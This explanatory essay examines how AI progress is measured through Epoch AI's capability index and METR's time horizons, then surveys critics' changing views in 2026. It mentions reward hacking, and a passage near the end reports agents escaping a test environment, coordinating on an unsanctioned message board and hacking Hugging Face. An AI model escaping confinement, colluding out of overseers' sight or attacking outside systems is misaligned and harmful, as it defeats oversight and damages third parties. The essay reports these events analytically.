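Epoch AI uses two benchmarks as examples: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, it gets about 2.6 answers right for each wrong one. The natural logarithm of 2.6 is about 0.95, and dividing that by 0.21 gives 4.5, so the model's capability is about 4.5 points above the difficulty, or about 150. For WeirdML, *α*(*C* − *D*) is then 0.08 × 4.5, or about 0.36, so the formula predicts a score of 59%. If the model actually scored 50% there, the best estimate of its capability would fall slightly.

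Nobody knows the difficulties in advance either, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. No model has taken every test, but the method works as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets. An early version of the index, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with others, and a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

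A single overall score also doesn't show how models differ on particular tasks. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench. Rankings near the top are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which contains the central estimates for three other models.

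### Did progress speed up in 2024?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Each figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set a record in their group, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

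The size of the speed-up depends on where the earlier trend line starts. Its first point, GPT-4, has a 90% interval more than nine ECI points wide, nearly as large as the whole rise that followed. When Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 and placed the break in April 2024, it found a rise of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. That is slightly less than a doubling, while rates of 6 and 14 points a year imply a factor of 2.3.

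Early statistical evidence for a break was thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of two it required for a detection. On synthetic data with no acceleration, its method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a stronger test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record, checked how well each predicted the later part, and repeated this as they added data. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The result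 held when the researchers adjusted for how often companies released models, which can make progress look faster than it is.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for much. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI itself warned that other skills may not have sped up as much.

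Part of the break could also come from the benchmarks themselves. Researchers design benchmarks around what current models can almost do, and many of the tests added since 2024 require long chains of reasoning. If these tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the older ones did, some of the apparent progress in the index may reflect the change in tests. The agreement with METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it seems, since those tasks are mostly programming too.

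The evidence supports a faster pace since 2024 on tasks with checkable answers, but it does not show that the pace is still increasing. Several curves that keep bending upward fitted almost as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. A brief lull is also little evidence of a slowdown. When Epoch AI collected its data on September 1, 2026, no model had beaten the score that Fable 5 set in June, and the record was nearly three points below the line. That was within the range the line allowed for the next record, and Epoch AI still gave the pace as 14 points a year in November.

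### Linear or exponential

For the same models, the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that five extra points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about 2.8 times a year, an increase of about sevenfold. The table follows a hypothetical model line that gains exactly 14 ECI points a year and each year takes a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope.

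| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 131.4 | 145.4 | 159.4 | 173.4 |
| Expected test score | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 358 |
| Time horizon, compared with the start | 1 | 7 | 49 | 338 |

Every row covers the same models, but the apparent pace of progress depends on the measure. Progress looks fast for two years and then almost stops on the test scores, looks steady throughout on the ECI, and looks explosive in the bottom two rows.

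The straight line in the ECI is partly a product of the formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this is true only if the assumption is correct. A different curve that fitted the scores equally well would keep the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them. A speed-up is a change in those distances over time, so its size also depends on the curve. On nearly any scale, though, the best models of 2026 are well ahead of those of 2023.

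## How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete in half of its attempts, which makes it easier to picture than ECI points. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR reasoned that longer tasks should be harder for agents because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

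### How METR measures it

METR needs a set of tasks and the time each one takes a person. In January 2026 it adopted a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

To get the human times, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very long attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid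 measured time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

The model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes without really doing the task, and correct the scores if needed.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the human time, the curve is

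chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. A computer searches for the two numbers, *h* and *β*, that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the other figure that METR publishes:

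80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Suppose a model attempts five tasks eight times each, with the results in the first two columns below.

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 75% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 75% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 25% | 21% |

The best fit has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 0.97, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is about 29 minutes (120 minutes × 0.24). With this slope, the odds of success roughly halve each time the task length doubles.

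The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a slope of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the model's odds of success by only about a third.

Some of METR's tasks closely resemble one another, so it sorts them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. METR calculates a 95% confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of families, tasks and attempts from the data, refitting the curve each time and discarding the most extreme 5% of the resulting horizons. The interval shows how much a horizon might have differed if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind, but it does not account for errors in the human times.

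### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR, models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

A model that succeeds at half of two-hour tasks can be reliable on some of them and fail consistently on others. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the suite. A model's attempts at a given task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, while a standard version of METR's formula, which treats the attempts as independent,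 predicts about 60%. An employer who knew which tasks a model could do would find the model much more useful than a 50% success rate suggests, but the horizon does not identify those tasks.

A task counts as long only if it is a single connected piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

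Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, discussed other misreadings in a note METR (2026) published in January. Doubling a model's horizon does not double the share of work it can take over. Even if the model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's follow-up research found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

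It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. METR's longest tasks at the time were all self-contained, but most human projects that take months involve working with other people. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so it could not answer the question from its data.

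### Results since March 2025

In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The original estimate held up with the larger suite, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
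|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row may match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months. That is a fifth shorter than on the old suite, although METR measured mostly the same models. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but the choice of tasks affects how fast AI appears to be improving.

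On the new suite, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just over three and a half hours for GPT-5, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to more than 12 hours.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February and corrected its horizon estimates on March 3. Its software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, still with a very wide confidence interval.

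In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours, well short of the top of that interval, and METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones.

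Kinniment and colleagues published results from a revised suite on November 20. According to Newsroom America, the revision added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which required judgment and gave the models much more trouble. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is shorter than the long-run figure but longer than the 89 days METR found in January for the period since 2024. Because the tasks changed, the two figures do not show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since January.

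### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

A doubling time depends on the ratio between early and late horizons. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would stay the same. Even an error that affects only the newest models has a limited effect on the long-run trend, because the horizons have grown so much.

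In a METR note of March 2026, Alexander Barry recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under several assumptions, each of which a reasonable analyst might have chosen.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for random errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
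| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is the lowest in the table, there were 13.2 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. Cutting the newest horizon by more than half therefore lengthens the doubling time by only about 9%.

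The same error matters far more over a short period. GPT-5 came out six months before Opus 4.6, and METR's figures imply a doubling every 3.4 months between them. If only the Opus 4.6 figure fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time would be about 10 months. A real correction would probably lower GPT-5's horizon somewhat too, but a claim that progress sped up within one half-year is still much weaker than a claim about seven years. Kwa passed on a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. METR has only estimates of how long most of the longest tasks take humans, so if it tends to guess too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

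Most of the changes that Barry tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. One reason is that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is flatter, which lengthens the horizon. Barry tested this by altering the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Barry also found, as did Nguyen and Fithian, that using the same slope for every model gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fit. Eight hours is therefore probably a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than twelve, although METR's interval includes both.

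Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimated that four in five single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, METR has often overestimated the times of the tasks that look longest. Barry's best attempt to correct for this lowered the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

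ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 included attempts in which a person gave up or got the answer wrong. METR ignores these when estimating how long a task takes people, even though a failure after five hours suggests that the task probably takes longer than that. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, whereas Barry's corrections lowered them. The reanalysis also found that if METR's testers as a group differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Neither change had much effect on the doubling time.

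ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias because METR had not released the necessary data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows. This error would change the estimated doubling time because it would affect only long tasks.

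### Objections and replies

In spring 2025, shortly after the chart appeared, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in their essay *The latest AI scaling graph* that the chart's vertical axis "simply doesn't make much sense". They admired the tasks. One is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Its instructions run to 3,000 words, and the recorded time for a human to complete it is almost 24 hours. They also thought METR's technical paper was mostly careful, unlike its blog posts and the excited discussion on social media.

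Marcus and Davis objected that the time a person needs for a task depends on many things that have little to do with how hard the task is for an AI. For example, counting the words in a passage takes a person longer if the passage is longer. METR had given GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes, but Marcus and Davis believed that one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right.

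Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time predicts AI success, using 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same amount. Human time predicted difficulty well across METR's whole suite, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. GPT-4's horizon lies in this range, so the example Marcus and Davis chose supports them. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and take up the same space on the chart.

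The problem mainly affects models of GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models, the new and old methods gave nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a general ability score without using the conversion to hours, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore ranks and spaces the models sensibly on these tasks, even if the hours on its axis are somewhat unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

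Marcus and Davis also objected that people were applying a chart about software to every kind of thinking. METR agrees that people should not do this. Kwa gave an example where the link between length and difficulty did not hold even within software, but did not know why. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's chance of completing it.

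Many people object to the 50% threshold, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. METR replies that 80% horizons, though much shorter, have grown at a very similar pace, and it expects the same at higher levels. That expectation is hard to test. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. The 80% figures are also weaker support than they seem, because METR calculates both horizons from the same curve with two parameters, so they are not independent measurements. Barry also found that other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% horizon.

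The shortage of measured human times is a more serious weakness. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. Kwa explained that building tasks and paying people to attempt them was very expensive, so the team did only enough to get a reliable overall trend. In tests, adding random errors to the human times barely changed that trend. This is good evidence for the trend since 2019, but it does not address Cunningham's worry about consistent errors in the longest tasks. METR has also pointed to similar trends in other fields. Nathan Witkin, who published a criticism of the chart in Transformer, replied to readers there that many of the human times behind those trends were also guesses.

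Another criticism is that the intervals are too wide to tell models apart. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. The overlap exaggerates the problem, because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise all their horizons together, so the comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than the estimate of either horizon. Kwa agreed, however, that the data cannot support fine distinctions, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

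METR compares its testers, who were new to each task, to new hires or freelancers, and Kwa acknowledged that top engineers would have been faster. The testers' motivation also matters. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post that compares models with METR's testers more directly, considered the case where well-motivated people were twice as fast on the longest tasks. In that case, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on the post's alternative measure would be only 36 minutes, but the estimated date when AI matches people on these tasks would move only from early to late 2026.

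METR cannot easily remove the bias caused by automatic scoring. Kwa conceded that to entirely avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would need to build tasks more realistic than the automatically scored ones that AI companies use in training. When Naam compared METR-style time horizons with work inside OpenAI, the horizons were far too long. Yet the critics mostly dispute what people infer from the chart. Witkin thought the chart could persuade someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering, but added that probably nobody still doubted it.

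## Who accepts that progress has been rapid, and who does not

Witkin exaggerated only slightly. A few scholars still reject the idea of "AI progress" altogether, but by 2026 many of the industry's well-known critics had said that the systems worked, and some had said they were improving fast. Critics who call the systems impressive were not necessarily surprised by them, and those who were surprised may still expect the same future as before.

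The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a collective statement. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "improving rapidly but unevenly" and write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present pace, or speed up sharply. Experts who disagree completely about the next five years can all accept that wording. Individual contributors need not endorse every sentence, so critics' own statements are better evidence of what critics believe.

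### Accepting that the systems work

Acknowledging what AI systems can do does not necessarily mean accepting that progress has been rapid. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that LeCun added that they "don't really deal with the real world" and that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. LeCun thought language models had succeeded because "language is easy". These remarks did not address how quickly the systems had gained their abilities.

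In September, two critics of the industry conceded that the technology is real. Karpf (2026) wrote in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* that AI "isn't vaporware" but that the promised AI future is. Doctorow (2026) made the same point in the title *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (LLM stands for large language model). Neither remark amounts to accepting the shared assessment that progress has been rapid.

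Programmers have gone further by describing a change over time. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who left the company years ago, called AI coding tools overhyped in October 2025, according to the blogger echosprint. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited better models that could stick with long tasks, but noted "a number of asterisks". His two statements are compatible because the tools changed between them.

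*November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) puts the turning point a month earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. After almost four decades of programming, Fowler stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and has left it to AI since. METR measured a less dramatic change, with a time horizon for Opus 4.5 only about 50% longer than GPT-5's. Fowler quotes the programmer Simon Willison's explanation that a model can get "incrementally better" and still cross a line beyond which it can solve many harder problems. If so, programmers can experience a leap even when the underlying trend is smooth, so their experience is weak evidence that progress sped up.

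Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, conceded in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deserved that description, but he denied that larger models deserved the credit. He has argued for 25 years that neural networks need help from symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules that people write. When Claude Code's source code leaked, he found a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, where the program follows if-then rules, and took it as vindication.

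That is weak evidence about what caused the improvement. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, and Karpathy credited the models. Fowler credited Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, so the program around the model may well matter. To find out how much, someone would have to run older and newer models inside the same program.

In November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called that proof "truly, genuinely amazing". The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Marcus had several reservations:

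- Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have found the proof alone.
- The proof runs to 250,000 pages, and as far as Marcus knew it had not yet yielded any new technique or general lesson.
- It relied on Lean, the proof-checking language, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it.

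The reliance on checkable mathematics is the most important of these, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly on measures heavy in programming and mathematics. Marcus also compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else. That comparison is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write most of the new code at Anthropic.

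### Surprise and changed forecasts

In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, Dylan Matthews worried that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, was chasing speculation about a technology that did not exist. Eleven years later, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

Matthews blamed the habit of assuming that if AI were going to matter, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and the habit of distrusting any argument that needed many leaps of imagination. Matthews now gives more weight to people who took AI seriously early, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast in 2024 that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026. Actual investment was on course for $650–700 billion. But Matthews still thinks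 it unlikely that the economy will grow 30% a year, and does not expect AI-run robot factories soon. Matthews works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk, so the admission was probably easier to make in 2026 than it would have been in 2015.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described surprise across a whole profession. He recalled that twenty years earlier, skeptical colleagues used to name the events that would make them worry: AI agents breaking out of confinement to hack websites, and AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By September 2026 both had happened.

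Aaronson accused some critics of responding to each new feat by denying that anyone had ever doubted it, and then naming a different feat. The charge is fair against people who never said in advance what would change their minds, but it fits Marcus less well. By his own account, he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. He also complained there that agents had not proved reliable in 2025, and Karpathy's remark supports that for nearly all of the year.

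Some people have revised their expectations. Kirgis (2026) writes in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that it was reasonable in the summer of 2025 to suspect that some progress had stalled. By March 2026, Kirgis took more seriously the chances that AI would greatly disrupt jobs, automate research, and make cyberattacks and biological attacks much easier to scale up. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought forward a forecast for superintelligence.

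People who expected fast progress were also surprised by how fast it was. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits a March 2025 article that argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers had accused Todd of repeating company hype, but the article's projections for the end of 2026 proved too low.

| Statement | AI has improved quickly | Progress was a surprise | Changed expectations |
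|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2026 | Granted present abilities only | No | No |
| Karpathy, February 2026 | Yes, in coding | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kirgis, March 2026 | Yes, judged by real-world influence | Partly | Yes, on jobs, research and attacks |
| Matthews, 2026 | Yes | Yes | More open to extreme forecasts |
| Aaronson, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the old warning signs have appeared |
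| Marcus, November 2026 | Granted a remarkable result in mathematics | By that result | No |

### Is there such a thing as AI?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the question of whether AI progress has been rapid. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s because, on Bender's account, they needed a label that would cover diverse projects and appeal to a funder. Today it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender wrote that using one name for all of them creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. If she is right, it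 is unclear what the claim that AI has progressed rapidly refers to.

Karpf made a similar complaint, describing a New York Times writer who tried to spend 48 hours without AI and had to give up email because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) applied the argument to the industry's opponents. They argue that people who protest against "AI" as though it were one powerful agent reinforce the companies' hype.

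The argument is a good objection to vague claims about "AI". A better spam filter is no evidence that chatbots have improved, and a speaker who switches between the two can make almost any claim sound true. But the argument doesn't undermine the measurements, because they cover named language models on specified tests and can be reported without the word "AI".

Bender's description of the systems as purpose-built also fits current language models poorly. Claude Mythos 5 did well both on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, and on the software problems in SWE-benchVerified. These results still fall well short of the flexible learning that Bender says the word "intelligence" implies, so the objection is stronger against the claim that the systems are general than against the record of rapid progress.

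### The hacking and mathematics of summer 2026

Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru discussed specific events in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review on September 22, 2026. They asked whether the public was seeing a run of civilization-changing breakthroughs or just marketing, and argued that the companies' claims tended to shrink once experts in the relevant field examined them.

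Gebru and Bender began with Anthropic's claim in late April that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities. They then turned to an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the essay (2026), they wrote that security experts saw the attack as a case of OpenAI neglecting basic precautions rather than of models acting on their own. Doctorow also rejected the phrase "go rogue". Another article in the same magazine, *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026), concluded that the incident pointed to badly trained models, not overly clever ones.

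The charge of negligence reached court in November, when California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Even if OpenAI is fully to blame, weak safeguards explain only how the agents got out, not how they then devised a successful attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system devising such an attack. The columnist disclosed a fiancé at Anthropic, but METR's investigation in August is harder to discount. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

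The mathematics is harder to judge. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In InternetUA's account of the essay, mathematicians were impressed at first, then found the work less novel than it had seemed, and some accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Two parts of this account have support elsewhere. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

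The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, since a computer has checked it. If OpenAI did borrow the central idea, the result is much weaker evidence of originality, but it would still show that about 10,000 AI agents could turn an idea into a complete proof in 88 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge also had heavy help from AI, according to Terence Tao, on a stronger result they released in November, in which the equations break down without any outside force. The two sides disagree about who deserves the credit, but both used AI to do the mathematics.

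Later events weakened the essay's suggestion that such claims shrink under scrutiny. Two weeks after it appeared, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated papers. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," which makes sense as a complaint only if AI can do such work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied that the group did not speak for mathematicians as a whole, though he too knew of no direct practical use for the results. The Riemann proof followed in November.

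Gebru and Bender made a stronger case about the limits of these results. According to InternetUA, they noted that programming and mathematics are convenient fields for tuning models because the answers can be checked. Marcus also makes this point. Gebru and Bender also cited a joint statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warned that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. Neither point is a reason to reject the measured results in those two fields.

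### What the agreement is worth

A statement is strong evidence if the speaker would have been unlikely to make it were it false. In symbols, its weight is a ratio:

weight = P(statement, if the claim is true) / P(statement, if the claim is false)

Kahn reported from Davos that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof is stronger evidence of rapid progress than that claim, because Marcus is a critic and Amodei runs an AI company. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an AI executive would announce rapid progress 95% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The announcement would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the progress were real, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. If a hostile critic would concede rapid progress 60% of the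 time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not, the concession would be 12 times as likely if the progress were real.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. According to Kahn, he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs, though he gave even odds of AGI within the decade. Hassabis has a commercial reason to praise his company's models, so on the generality claim his remark carries more weight than the same remark from LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that is building a rival to language models.

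Some people concede progress without giving up their earlier views. Marcus praised Claude Code, but his praise supported a theory he had defended for decades. It would have been a stronger concession if he had also admitted that scaling had worked better than expected.

Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when they share a source. If ten critics each reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, and each statement had a weight of 3, the weights would multiply to 3^10, or about 59,000. If all ten had only read METR's chart, their combined weight could not exceed the chart's. Many people who say that progress has been fast rely on METR or Epoch AI, so errors in those organizations' data would mislead all of them.

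Programmers who judge AI on their own work are more independent witnesses. echosprint quoted a Google engineer who gave Claude Code a description of a problem the engineer's team had been working on since the previous year. In an hour it produced what they had built, though the engineer called the result imperfect. Karpathy, Fowler and this engineer could see without a benchmark that the tools had changed. Even they are not fully independent, since Fowler quotes Willison, Willison reproduced Karpathy's remarks, and enthusiasm spreads easily among people who read one another. They also all write software, where benchmarks already showed the fastest gains, and the group includes no manager, doctor or lawyer who reports a comparable change.

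## How researchers' forecasts have changed

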